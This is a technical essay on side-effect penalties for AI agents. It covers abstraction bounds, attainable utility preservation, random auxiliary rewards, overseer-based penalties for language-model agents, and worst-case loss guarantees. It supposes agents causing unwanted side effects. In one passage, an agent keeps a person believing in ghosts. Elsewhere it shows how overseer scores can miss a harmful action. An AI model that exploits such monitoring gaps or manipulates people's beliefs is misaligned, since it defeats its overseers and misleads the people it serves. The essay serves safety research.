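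### Bounds from a game

Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2006) found a better way to handle inexact merges in *Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*. They treat the merged model as a game with two players. When play arrives in a group of merged states, the first player chooses which of the original states it is. The second player, who here represents the agent, then chooses an action available in that state. If the first player always makes the choice that is worst for the agent, the result is a lower bound on what the agent can achieve from any state in the group. If both players help the agent, the result is an upper bound. With discounting, the bounds for a group G other than the target satisfy

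lower(G) = γ × min over states s in G, max over actions a, of Σ over groups H of p(H | s, a) × lower(H)

upper(G) = γ × max over states s in G, max over actions a, of Σ over groups H of p(H | s, a) × upper(H)

The target must be a group of its own, with both bounds equal to 1.

A measure of options must keep the two players separate. If one opponent controlled both choices, it could make the agent stand still forever, and the lower bound would be 0 for every state except the target. In a small example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the highest probability of reaching the target is 18/19, or about 0.947. The game gives bounds of 0.889 and 1, while a model that doesn't separate the players gives bounds of 0.7 and 1. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) also warns that combining the two kinds of choice gives very loose bounds.

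The vase world shows how a verifier can improve the bounds. The verifier starts with the target C in one group and the other four states in another. The lower bound for the large group is 0, because the first player can choose a or b, and the upper bound is 0.9, because the first player can choose A or B. Walking through the vase therefore loses between 0 and 0.9 of this option, which is correct but useless. The verifier then splits the group where the two bounds rely on different choices, which puts A with B and a with b. In the new game, both bounds are 0.9 for the first pair and 0 for the second. The procedure identifies the vase as relevant to reaching C without being given that information, and it stops at the exact merge.

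Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2010) automated this in *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*. They prove that splitting groups never makes the bounds looser, and that for a finite model the process ends with bounds as close as the user wants. One of their test cases was a protocol that a new device uses to pick a network address. For the largest version, with about 2.1 million states, the process needed 855 groups and 55 minutes to bring the bounds within 0.01% of each other. A protocol for reaching consensus, with about 1.3 million states, needed 4,144 groups and nine and a half hours.

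Each of these runs checked one property. A verifier that estimates relative reachability from 1,060 sampled targets would need about 40 days at 55 minutes per target. It would also have to keep running until the bounds are close at both the baseline and current states. The 2010 program built the full model before reducing it, so it couldn't be used on a model too large to list. Storm's version builds the game directly from a high-level description, so it can handle even some infinite models.

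Schmidt and colleagues group states by the reasons a property holds. In their running example, an electric taxi must not run out of battery, and states that are safe for the same reasons form one group, even if only some of them include a passenger. They compared averaging, games and models that give an interval for each transition probability. Games and intervals both give guaranteed bounds, and games performed best overall. Finding the reasons currently requires analyzing the whole model first, though reasons found in a small model often carried over to larger ones. For a house with many rooms, an analysis of one room might therefore show that the vase matters and the lamps do not.

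Positions in real rooms are continuous, and grouping them more finely doesn't always help. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2026) shows that a common way of building interval models isn't guaranteed to converge to the true probability as the cells shrink. In an invented example, a robot pushes a vase that is equally likely to end up near the back of a shelf or near the front edge, but the model doesn't specify which of two neighbouring cells it occupies at either end. Each of the four cells then gets a probability interval from 0 to 0.5. Both front cells can have probability 0.5 at once under these intervals, so the upper bound on the vase ending up near the edge is 1 instead of 0.5. A set-valued model records that the two front cells together have probability one half, and Gracia and Lahijanian prove that such models do converge. *Beyond Interval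 MDPs* (2025) similarly reports tighter bounds from a richer type of model than from intervals.

### Turner's objection to world states

All of these methods preserve the value of a goal that someone has already stated. They don't determine whether reaching a particular state is worth counting, and Turner has since argued that we shouldn't look to the state of the world for an answer. Rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would change that state enormously without mattering to anyone, while losing your keys changes it very little and may ruin your day. Learning that steam consists of molecules changes how a person describes the world, but not how big an unexpected $20,000 bonus feels to them. Turner concludes that an event has an impact on someone if it changes how well they can get what they want. In his view, measuring the ability to reach states, weighted by how much people care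 about them, would be a more complicated version of the same idea.

This seems right about equal weights. Stars raise the same problem as dust on a larger scale, and a model that includes them would make relative reachability worse. With the auxiliary reward "vase intact", AUP's scaled penalty for breaking the vase stays at 0.9 however the model describes stars, lamps or shards.

The modellers have to write the auxiliary rewards, which Turner and colleagues define as functions of the model's own states and actions. In the model that records only location, they therefore cannot write a reward for keeping the vase intact. They can still write a reward for being at the goal, and with that reward the scaled penalty is 0.111 both for walking through the vase and for the last step of the detour.

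Random rewards bring the counting problem back in a worse form. Turner and colleagues drew a separate reward between 0 and 1 for each state in their experiments. If an agent can reach and stay in any of *n* states, the best one has an expected reward of n/(n + 1) per step. Ignoring travel time, breaking the vase lowers this from 5/6 to 2/3, a loss of 0.167. With twenty lamps in the model, more than two million states have a broken vase, and the best of them almost certainly has a reward close to 1. The loss falls to about 0.0000003, while undiscounted relative reachability stays at 0.6. Basing the random rewards on a few features would avoid this, but someone would have to choose those features.

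Turner accepts that the description matters to some extent, because it can't treat the whole world as a single state and has to be able to represent what people care about. A commenter replied that the second requirement is the hard part, because people's goals refer to things in their own model of the world, and those things may not exist. For example, someone may want ghosts to be happy. An agent that preserves this person's *expected* ability to please ghosts has a reason to keep them believing in ghosts, and it is unclear what preserving the real ability would mean. AUP therefore solves the problem of how to count states, but modellers must still decide which distinctions a reward can refer to.

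### Options missing from the model

Suppose the agent throws away the vase, which belonged to the owner's grandmother, and replaces it with a perfect copy. In the five-state model, the agent is still at A with an intact vase, just as if it had done nothing, so relative reachability and AUP both give a penalty of 0. Changing the weights, auxiliary rewards, discount factor or baseline doesn't help, because every measure in the family takes the model's states as input, and replacing the vase leads to the same state as doing nothing. Refinement doesn't help either, because it can split a group of the model's states but not a single state.

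Testing the model against the world would reveal some missing distinctions. If vases with a hairline crack break more often, two situations that the model treats as the same state will behave differently. The model then has wrong transition probabilities as well as a missing distinction, and someone with enough data could notice. But the copy and the original stand in the same place, hold the same flowers and break equally easily, so no amount of data on the model's own variables would show that one is irreplaceable. The modellers could find that out only by asking the owner, or by including every object's origin in case it matters.

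Dalrymple and colleagues advise including too much in a world model rather than too little. This is sound for a specification with stated goals, such as keeping the original vase intact, because irrelevant detail only adds computing time, and exact merging can recover some of that. The advice is risky for an equally weighted average over states, because each added detail changes the score of everything else.

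## How are auxiliary goals chosen, and how well have sampled ones worked?

A model that records whether the vase is intact lets designers write a goal about the vase, but someone still has to write it. Side-effect measures are meant for designers who can't foresee everything that matters, so researchers have looked for ways to produce auxiliary goals without listing them by hand. Each way needs some input from the designers, and each can leave something out:

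| Source of the goals | What designers supply | What they can leave out by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Every state | a description of the states, and perhaps weights | distinctions missing from the description |
| A random reward for each state | the same description and a number of draws | losses that affect a small share of the states |
| A random reward over a learned image encoding | images from exploration and a network that compresses them | details that the images or the encoding don't contain |
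| Earlier tasks | the rewards and learned values of those tasks | things that no earlier task involved |
| A distribution over future tasks | a list or log of tasks, with probabilities | rare tasks, and things people value without asking for them |

Using every state leaves out nothing that the model describes, but it is usually too expensive. The other methods work with fewer goals.

### Five random rewards in a small grid

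In their first gridworld experiments, Turner and colleagues gave AUP 30 random rewards by default. When they varied the number for the version that learns without a model, they found that five were enough. In the blog post *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner adds that using fewer rewards hurt performance most in the crate grid, which has significantly more states than the others (the off-switch grid has only about 19).

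Turner and colleagues take the result as evidence that optimal values are correlated, meaning that a state that is bad for one goal tends to be bad for many others. Without this correlation, they argue, one would have to draw an enormous number of reward functions before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects".

The vase world shows how such a correlation can arise. If we ignore travel time, the optimal value of a random reward function is the highest reward per step among the reachable states. The agent can reach all five states from A, but only a and b from b. Breaking the vase therefore lowers the optimal value only if the best of the five states is one of the three with an intact vase, which has a probability of 3/5. A single random reward function fails to detect the loss with probability 0.4, and five independent ones all fail with probability 0.4⁵, or about 0.01. A reward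 function can detect the loss without resembling "keep the vase intact", as long as its highest reward is in a state that the agent can no longer reach.

In general, if an action puts a share *f* of the reachable states out of reach and opens up no new ones, *k* random rewards all miss it with probability (1 − f)ᵏ:

| Share of states lost | One reward misses | Five miss | 30 miss | Rewards needed for a 99% chance of detection |
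|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 5 | 0.40 | 0.01 | below 0.001 | 6 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.04 | 44 |
| 3 in 203 | 0.985 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 310 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.97 | 4,603 |

The third row shows the vase world with 100 arrangements of shards. The agent destroys the same vase as in the first row, but a sample of 30 random rewards now fails to detect the loss almost two times out of three. When a reward does detect it, the measured loss is usually tiny, as in the example with twenty lamps.

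So the correlation exists where side effects remove a large share of the states, as in a small grid. Random rewards are most likely to miss damage that creates more configurations than it removes. Breakage often does this, since an object can have many more broken configurations than intact ones. A verifier with an explicit model could compute *f* for a particular kind of damage by searching from the states before and after it, and so work out how many rewards to draw. But someone would first have to specify the damage, which random rewards were supposed to make unnecessary.

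### A test on goals the agent had not seen

In their 2022 paper on goals revealed later, Turner and colleagues measured how well an AUP agent does once someone corrects it. The agent acts for ten steps under its original reward, then learns the true goal and pursues it optimally. Its score is the discounted reward for the true goal over the whole period. They compared AUP, using 20 random auxiliary rewards, with an agent that only maximizes the original reward. They tested both agents in two grids, Options, where the agent can push a crate into a corner, and Damage, where it can bump into a person, who then disappears.

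| AUP's score minus the plain agent's | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 1,000 random goals on which AUP did better | 78% | 49% |
| Median difference for the random goals | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Mean difference for the random goals | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Reach the goal without the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The inverse of that goal | −2 | −20 |

The highest possible score for a random goal is 250, so the median gain in Options is about 4% of the maximum. As Turner and colleagues say, the large gains in the fourth row are unsurprising because AUP was designed to pass these tests. The goal in that row subtracts 2 for the side effect, and this penalty adds up to 500 if the agent incurs it forever.

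The inverse goal, which rewards the side effect, is more informative. The AUP agent does worse on it during the first ten steps but loses little overall, because it can still push the crate or bump into the person afterwards. The plain agent can't recover in this way under the original goal, because it can't undo what it has done.

The 1,000 random goals come from the same distribution as the auxiliary rewards, which should favor AUP. Yet in Damage, AUP did no better than the plain agent on about half of them. Turner and colleagues are unsure why. One possible reason is that the person paces back and forth, which changes the state at every step, so the agent can't stay in the state that a random goal rewards most. Once the person has disappeared, nothing else moves and the agent can stay in its best state for good. For many random goals, the best plan after the correction may therefore be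 to bump into the person anyway, in which case the agent gains nothing by waiting.

If this is right, random rewards undervalue anything that moves by itself. A reward that depended only on whether the person was unharmed would not have this problem, but designers would have to write it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution of possible goals is also hard to specify in practice. They think the behavior produced by existing side-effect methods is reasonably insensitive to the choice of distribution, and they call for more theory on this point.

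### One learned reward in SafeLife

Assigning a separate random reward to each state is impractical in a world with billions of states, because an agent would need far too much experience to learn the values. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used a learned encoding instead. They tested it in SafeLife, a set of randomly generated levels based on Conway's Game of Life, where grid cells live or die depending on how many of their neighbors are alive, so a small disturbance can spread far. The agent earns rewards for building gray patterns or removing red ones. The levels also contain green patterns that don't affect the reward, and the side-effect score measures how much the final green cells differ from what they would have been without the agent.

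The agent first explores at random for 100,000 steps. An autoencoder, which is a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them, then learns to summarize each view of the level as a single number. This number is the only auxiliary reward. Another network spends a million steps learning its values, and the agent trains with the AUP penalty for the remaining 3.9 million. The table compares the result with PPO, a standard learning algorithm that received only the task reward:

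| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | higher than PPO's |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | similar |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |

AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks, although no one had told the agent about green cells. The best result comes from the only task on which Turner and colleagues tuned the settings, and it may be partly luck. When they later varied the settings on that task, using other random levels, the default version still caused just over half as many side effects as PPO. Their data also suggest that performance depends on which levels the agent trains on. They tested agents on their training levels except in one part of that later experiment, where every episode used a new level. There,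 a 16-number encoding could still cut side effects significantly without reducing the task reward.

Two other agents help show what the learned encoding contributes. One used a random weighted sum of the pixels as its auxiliary reward. It caused 48% fewer side effects than PPO in the task with new cells, but no fewer when removing patterns, and it also did worse than the learned encoding in the other two tasks. The other agent received a penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state. It caused fewer side effects than AUP when removing patterns and when there were more green cells, because nothing changes by itself in those tasks and so its penalty closely tracks the side-effect score. But it earned less reward than AUP in every task, and usually none when new cells kept appearing.

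Turner and colleagues suggest that one reward can be enough because destroying patterns lowers optimal value for many rewards at once, so the optimal value of any single one is likely to fall. By the same reasoning, more rewards should do at least as well, but the agents did poorly with four or eight. This surprised them, since additional rewards had reduced side effects in the small grids.

However, the test with more rewards may be weak evidence about variety. It used the default encoding, which produces a single number that serves as the auxiliary reward. If all the rewards in a set shared an encoder, as the description suggests, eight rewards were eight networks trained on the same goal. Poor results with copies of one goal would be evidence about how the networks learned the values, not about how many goals an agent needs. Turner and colleagues also suspect that the penalty helps the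 agent learn the task, since AUP learned faster than PPO once it began training with the penalty. Correlated optimal values would not explain this faster learning.

With a single auxiliary reward, the penalty also depends partly on chance, as the vase world shows. If the encoder's number is 1 when the vase is intact and 0 when it is broken, breaking the vase from A gives an AUP penalty of 9, before any scaling. But training an autoencoder doesn't determine which state gets the 1. If the broken vase does, the agent can earn the reward at any time by breaking the vase, and doing so now instead of one step later gives a penalty of only 0.9. Designers could remove this dependence by adding the inverse of each auxiliary reward. The average penalty would then be 4.95 either way, but this requires computing twice as many values.

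A certificate based on a learned encoding would be hard to interpret even if the values were exact. It would show how much the agent's actions change the agent's ability to raise a number computed from the encoding, but no one has specified how that number relates to the vase. The encoder may also have left out the vase, since a small object contributes little to the reconstruction of an image.

### Earlier tasks and expected requests

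Goals that people have set are easier to interpret. Turner and colleagues suggest training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and keeping the values it learned for each task. When the agent later gets a more ambitious task, those values supply the auxiliary goals, and the agent is penalized for damaging vases, making a mess or interfering with the equipment. They expect a small set of such goals to be enough even when the agent can't see the whole state, but they did not test this.

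The protection covers only what earlier tasks involved. A robot that has only made deliveries has a goal about reaching its destination but none about the vase, so it gets no extra penalty for breaking it on the way. Ornaments are especially easy to miss because their owners value them but never assign tasks that use them.

Robotics researchers have used explicit distributions over future tasks, though to save effort and not to prevent harm. Dhakal, Talukder and Stein (2023), in *Anticipatory Planning*, consider a household robot that receives its tasks one at a time. Among the states *s′* that complete the current task, it looks for the one with the lowest

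cost of reaching s′ + Σ over tasks i of P(i) × cost of task i from s′

where P(i) is the probability that task *i* comes next. In simulated worlds of colored blocks, Dhakal and colleagues wrote 20 to 25 tasks for each world by hand and made them equally likely. A neural network learned to estimate the sum. Over 100 sequences of ten tasks in each of 32 worlds, the average cost per task fell from 827.8 to 785.1, or by 5%. It fell by 11% if the robot could also rearrange the blocks before receiving its first task.

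The sum resembles the future-task reward without a reference agent and has the same weakness. A robot that rearranges a room before anyone has asked for anything interferes if someone left the objects where they were for a reason. The choice of tasks also matters. None of them involves the white blocks, so these count only as clutter to be moved out of the way, even if one is somebody's keepsake.

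A log of past requests could replace the handwritten list, but it would protect rare tasks poorly. A task that makes up one request in a thousand has a 37% chance of being absent from a log of 1,000 requests. Even if the log includes the task at its true frequency, making it impossible lowers the average by at most 0.001, and any limit that lets the robot do its work would be far higher than that. A fire extinguisher would therefore have almost no protection. Designers can give such tasks more weight if they think of them.

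Another option is to learn the penalty directly from feedback, as Saisubramanian and colleagues do for negative side effects, according to *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*. This avoids choosing goals, but people can only give feedback on effects they recognize as harmful. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* takes its values from situations the agent imagines, so the result depends on which ones it imagines.

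### Penalties for language-model agents

Language models act in settings where nobody can write out the states, let alone compute optimal values. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* keeps the form of AUP's penalty but replaces the optimal values with scores from "overseers", which can be any programs that rate actions, and compares each action with a designated cautious one. In one experiment a language model played text-based adventure games, and five smaller models rated its options for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The designers thus chose the auxiliary set by hand, as a list of values instead of a list of side effects. The penalty weight rises after each violation and falls otherwise, so as to keep the violation rate near a target. With a target of 10%, the two games gave these results:

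| Agent | First game: violations | First game: reward | Second game: violations | Second game: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the cautious action | 0% | 35 | 0% | 250 |
| With overseers | 10.9% | 49 | 8.2% | 332 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54 | 30% | 435 |

The violation rates are weak evidence of whether the overseers were well chosen, because the weight adjusts until the target is met. In a separate experiment with AI-written code, some of it deliberately flawed, even a single overseer kept the rate at 7.1% for a target of 5%, and ten brought it to 4.7%. Better overseers should instead lead to higher rewards. An agent that chose at random between the cautious and unrestricted policies, with odds that gave the same violation rates, would earn roughly 45 in the first game and 301 in the second. The overseers' scores of 49 and 332 are somewhat better, but rewards varied a lot between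 the ten runs. The cautious action also came from a language model that had already counted the ethical violations of each option, so the overseers did not have to find a safe action.

Overseers, like random rewards, can miss a loss. If every overseer gives a harmful action the same score as the cautious action, its penalty is zero, and increasing the penalty's weight will not exclude it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* therefore assumes in its proof that every action except the cautious one has a positive penalty. The scores also rate the action itself and need not reflect what remains attainable afterwards. For example, an overseer might rate deleting an old folder as tidy without knowing that it held the only backup.

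The paper also compares its adaptive-weight method with fixed-weight AUP in a gridworld, where both use exact optimal values for sparing each of eight species. In a 70-step run in summer, when animals are plentiful, the adaptive method caused 61 units of harm and the fixed-weight method caused 88. Since both used the same goals, the difference comes from how they set the weight.

Nayebi's proofs don't assume any particular auxiliary functions, only that they are sufficiently different from the agent's other objectives. Nayebi suggests examples such as a working off-switch and a preserved power supply. For language models, Nayebi proposes measuring the penalty as a distance between internal representations, which takes only one pass through the network. However, two situations can have similar representations even though a file is recoverable in only one of them. Nayebi lists extending the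 method to agents that use tools for hours as future work.

Other researchers have gone back to explicit lists. *RLVP* (2026) trains language-model agents with a reward for completing the task and a separate penalty for breaking stated rules, such as reading something before changing it or not repeating a request that has just been refused. On a set of simulated administration and customer-service tasks, nearly all episodes had no violations and task success remained high. On a harder benchmark that the model rarely solved, the penalty cut harmful actions to about a sixth. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes a more direct approach, in which the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's provider label it as read-only or destructive, though the standard treats these labels as advisory. A verifier can check a rule or a label without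 computing optimal values, but neither protects an option that its author didn't think of.

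## Can a guarantee cover every goal in a class?

Rules and labels protect the options their authors list, and random goals protect the options that are drawn. A stronger guarantee would cover every goal in a stated class, including goals nobody has listed or drawn.

### What a sample of goals proves

Suppose a verifier draws 30 auxiliary goals at random, the default number in Turner and colleagues' experiments, and finds that an agent's action keeps the loss for each within the limit. If the loss exceeded the limit for a share *q* of all such goals, the chance of all 30 passing would be (1 − *q*)³⁰, which is below 5% when *q* is above about 9.5%. So the verifier can state with 95% confidence that the loss exceeds the limit for at most about 9.5% of goals drawn in the same way. If one of the 30 fails, this bound rises to about 14.9%. A bound of 1% requires 299 goals without a failure, and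 a bound of 0.1% requires 2,995.

For a guarantee to cover every goal in a class, the verifier has to check the goals one by one. An average loss of 1% could mean that every goal has become slightly harder, or that one goal in a hundred has become impossible.

The result does not limit the loss for the worst goal. In the version of the vase world with 100 arrangements of shards, breaking the vase lowers the optimal value for only about 1.5% of random rewards, if we ignore travel time. An agent that breaks the vase therefore satisfies the guarantee "at most 5% of random goals lose anything", even though the goal of having an intact vase loses all its value.

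The result also doesn't apply to goals from another distribution, and the vase owner's goals aren't drawn at random from the one sampled. Transferring the result to real goals requires knowing that no goal is more than *c* times as likely among them as in the draw. At most *c* × 9.5% of real goals would then exceed the limit, but this bound is uninformative once *c* reaches 11, because it is above 100%. Putting flowers in the vase is probably thousands of times as likely to be a goal in a household as among random rewards. Turner and colleagues tested AUP on goals it had not seen, and argued that a method which scores highly for a wide range of goals deserves more confidence for arbitrary ones. That inductive argument is sensible, but a verifier can't derive a bound from it.

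### One bound for all non-negative rewards

A guarantee for an infinite class of goals is possible, and the argument is short. Let *s* be the agent's state and *s′* the baseline state. Whatever the goal, an agent in *s* can first go to *s′* and then do what it would have done from there. If rewards are never negative, the trip costs it nothing except time, so

V(s; r) ≥ R(s; s′) × V(s′; r)

for every non-negative reward function *r*. The earlier shortcut for reachability is a special case. If rewards also never exceed 1, the value at the baseline is at most 1/(1 − γ), which gives

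loss = V(s′; r) − V(s; r) ≤ (1 − R(s; s′)) / (1 − γ)

When the agent can stay in *s′*, this is exactly the worst loss. It occurs under the reward function that gives 1 for each step in *s′* and 0 everywhere else. The optimal value is then 1/(1 − γ) at *s′* and R(s; s′)/(1 − γ) at *s*.

With γ = 0.9, stepping onto the detour in the vase world lowers the optimal value of any goal by at most 1, because the agent can return to the start in one step, which makes R(C; A) 0.9. Breaking the vase can lower it by as much as 10, the highest value any goal can have. An agent that never breaks the vase is always within two steps of the start, so it never loses more than 1.9 on any goal compared with doing nothing. This bound holds for every reward function on the five states with values between 0 and 1, and the verifier needs only three reachabilities to prove it. If rewards range from −1 to 1, the bounds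 double, because adding 1 to every reward shifts the range to 0 to 2 without changing the differences in value. AUP also counts gains, so the verifier needs the reachability in the other direction too. Breaking the vase can raise an optimal value by at most (1 − R(A; b))/(1 − γ), which is 1.

The bound is also never larger than the expected number of steps the agent needs to get back. If each attempt to set a toppled vase upright succeeds half the time, the agent needs two steps on average, and toppling the vase lowers the value of any goal by at most 1.82. Learning theorists use the same argument for agents that maximise their average reward over an endless run. With rewards between 0 and 1, according to *REGAL* (2012), the advantage of starting in one state instead of another is at most the one-way diameter, roughly the expected number of steps to the most valuable state from the state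 furthest from it. *Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Multinomial Logistic Function Approximation* (2024) quotes a lemma that extends this to discounted values, with an extra factor of two in the bound. The direct argument above avoids that factor when the bound is the return time itself.

If the agent can't stay in the baseline state, the bound can be much too high. Suppose the vase world includes a clock that never stops. An agent that has stepped onto the detour by time 1 can never again be at the start at time 1, so the bound is 10. But by time 3 it can be anywhere it could have been without the detour, so it can miss at most the rewards at times 1 and 2. The true worst loss is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, for a goal that rewards being at the start at time 1 and at b at time 2.

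The worst loss is the unreachability measure that Krakovna and colleagues started with in 2018, 1 − R(s; s′), divided by 1 − γ. Using the widest class of goals therefore amounts to measuring plain reversibility, and it has the same omelette problem. Krakovna and colleagues observe in the 2020 paper that a reward for reversibility treats breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire alike, and here the worst loss is 10 for both.

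In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) define safety as the ability to return. Their agent explores unfamiliar terrain, and its operators may recall it at a random time. A policy is δ-safe if the agent can then get home with probability at least δ. They allow δ to be less than 1 because most environments carry a small chance of an accident whatever the agent does. When the transition probabilities are uncertain, they prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. They therefore enforce a stricter condition that is easy to compute.

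### Leaving out the strange goals

The goal that makes breaking an egg look catastrophic rewards the agent for keeping the world in exactly one state, with every egg where it was. Few people have that goal, so a verifier could ask for a guarantee over a smaller class of goals that someone might plausibly have.

One small class consists of goals about single features. Klassen and colleagues describe a state as a list of facts that are true or false, as is usual in symbolic planning. In their simplest definition, a side effect is any fact that the plan changes and the goal did not mention. This counts changes instead of lost options, so moving a cup across the table is as bad as breaking it. But a verifier can use the same list to check whether the agent can still make each fact true, and still make it false. For twenty vases, the verifier then has to check only 40 goals instead of a million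 states. A limit on each goal protects rare goals as well as common ones. One reason to want this, which Klassen and colleagues mention, is to leave people free to choose goals that nobody expects. For example, a separate goal for having a working fire extinguisher protects it fully, however rarely anyone needs it.

A larger class contains mixtures of features. The reward is then

r(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

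where each φ is a feature, such as 1 if the vase is intact and 0 otherwise, and each *w* is a weight that says how much the feature matters. The verifier does not know the weights, but it knows limits on them. More generally, the class can be any set of reward functions that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Such a set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners.

Bounds on the weights can solve the omelette problem. Suppose an intact vase and being at the goal are each worth between 0 and 1 per step, and whole eggs are worth between 0 and 0.05. Breaking the eggs then loses at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, breaking the vase loses up to 10, and stepping onto the detour loses nothing. A loss limit of 1 therefore allows the omelette and the detour but not the broken vase. This works only because someone set the eggs' maximum value at a twentieth of the vase's. Turner and colleagues reject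 robust optimisation over a set of reward functions because the designers may be unable to specify a reasonable set.

### Two errands and one unit of fuel

Checking each feature separately does not cover mixtures of them. Suppose a robot has two units of fuel and can't get more. It may later have to collect medicine and post a letter, and each errand uses one unit. If the robot wastes a unit now, it can still do either errand but not both. A verifier that checks the two goals separately would miss this loss.

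Let the medicine be worth *w* and the letter 1 − w, and ignore discounting. With two units the robot earns w + (1 − w) = 1. With one unit it does the more valuable errand and earns the larger of *w* and 1 − w. The loss is therefore

loss = min( w, 1 − w )

The fraction of value lost is 0 if only one errand matters and 0.5 if both matter equally. With ten equally weighted errands and ten units, a robot that wastes nine units loses nine tenths of the value, even though it can still do any one of the errands.

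Krakovna and colleagues assume that complex future tasks can often be split into simple ones. In their example, an agent that avoids breaking two vases can still do a task that involves both. This works for vases because using one does not use up the other, but errands that need fuel, battery charge, money or time all draw on the same supply. If each errand needs one unit, checking pairs of errands would detect a wasted unit when there are two errands and two units, but not when there are three of each, because the two remaining units are enough for any pair. Checking every combination would detect the waste, but ten errands have 1,023 combinations.

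The future-task reward accounts for the fuel if the model records which errands the robot has completed, because "both errands done" is then a separate state and the measure includes every state as a possible goal. A verifier can miss the loss of fuel if it replaces complete states with single features to reduce the number of goals. Requiring every complete state to remain reachable would not solve this, because one of those states is the baseline with its two units of fuel, so the requirement would again amount to reversibility. In practice, the designers would have to notice that the errands share a fuel supply and add the combinations of features they care about as goals.

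### Why the worst mixture is hard to find

A fixed policy's expected reward is the sum of each weight times the discounted number of steps for which the policy makes that feature true, so it is linear in the weights. The optimal value is the maximum of these linear functions. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) points out that it is therefore piecewise linear and convex, meaning that its graph is made of flat pieces and never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. For the robot with one unit of fuel, the graph of max(w, 1 − w) is V-shaped.

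A convex function on a polytope is highest at one of the corners, so for a single optimal value a verifier would need to check only the corners. But the loss is one convex function minus another:

worst loss = max over r in the class of [ V(s′; r) − V(s; r) ]

Subtracting the V turns it upside down. In the fuel example the loss is 0 at both corners, w = 0 and w = 1, and highest halfway between them.

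To be useful, a bound on V(s′; r) − V(s; r) must use the same reward r in both terms. Subtracting the lowest value of V(s; r) over the class from the highest value of V(s′; r) gives a sound bound, but it compares the best goal in one state with the worst goal in the other. For rewards between 0 and 1, that bound is 10 − 0 = 10 for every action, including doing nothing.

Even when the worst case lies at a corner, finding it can be hard, because a polytope described by a short list of inequalities can have an enormous number of corners. We can show this hardness using 3-SAT, the standard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause contains three conditions, such as "x is true" or "y is false", and at least one of them must hold. The problem can be represented as a road with one stop per clause, where the agent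 picks one of the three conditions at each stop. Each variable has an unknown weight *t* between 0 and 1. Picking the condition that the variable is true earns a reward of *t*, and picking the condition that it is false earns 1 − *t*, with the rewards scaled up to cancel the discounting. If an accident leaves the agent unable to earn anything, the loss is the most it could have earned on the road. The worst loss over all possible weights equals the number of clauses exactly when some assignment satisfies all of them. A program that always found the worst loss would therefore solve 3-SAT, which is NP-hard.

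A verifier can show that an agent exceeds the limit by producing one goal whose loss is too large, which anyone can check by computing two optimal values. Showing that the agent stays within the limit is harder, because the verifier has to rule out such a loss for every goal in the class.

### Methods from research on minimax regret

Research on planning with uncertain rewards addresses a closely related problem. The regret of a policy for a reward function is the difference between the optimal value and what the policy earns. Its maximum regret is the largest such difference over a class of rewards, and a minimax-regret policy makes this maximum as small as possible. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) explains that if the maximum is δ, no other policy would have earned more than δ extra, whichever reward in the class is the true one.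 The paper contrasts this with the more common approach of maximising the worst-case value, which tends to produce overly cautious policies. This is also a reason to measure lost options by differences, since an agent should not fail because of goals that were hopeless from the start.

Regret is the difference between the optimal value and a fixed policy's value, while lost options are the difference between two optimal values. A fixed policy's value is linear in the reward, so regret is convex in the reward and highest at a corner of the reward set. Even so, Xu and Mannor (2009) prove in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* that computing a minimax-regret strategy is NP-hard when the rewards are uncertain.

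Regan and Boutilier compute the maximum regret of a policy with a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program needs one yes-or-no variable for each combination of state and action, and solving it took up almost all of the computing time. They also tried letting these variables take fractional values, then using the reward this produced. That is much faster and came close to the optimum in their tests, but it gives only a lower bound on the maximum regret. A lower bound suits their purpose, which is to decide what to ask the user, but a verifier needs an upper bound.

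Their 2010 paper has a more useful idea. A policy is nondominated if it is optimal for at least one reward in the class. Only these policies matter to the maximum, because whichever reward is worst, the best response to it is one of them. The idea carries over to lost options. For one fixed policy *g* that starts at the baseline state, the verifier looks for the reward that maximises

(what g earns from s′ under r) − V(s; r)

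This is a linear function minus a convex one, and a linear program can maximise it. Its variables are *r* and a value for each state, and the values must satisfy the inequalities that define optimal values in an ordinary MDP. The verifier solves one such program for each nondominated policy and takes the highest result. In the fuel example, the only policy needed at the baseline is to do both errands. The program maximises 1 − v, where *v* must be at least *w* and at least 1 − w. The maximum loss is 0.5, at w = 0.5.

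The cost depends on how many nondominated policies there are. Regan and Boutilier counted them in random MDPs with 64 states, varying the number of parameters in the reward. The figures are averages over 20 MDPs:

| Reward parameters | Nondominated policies | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

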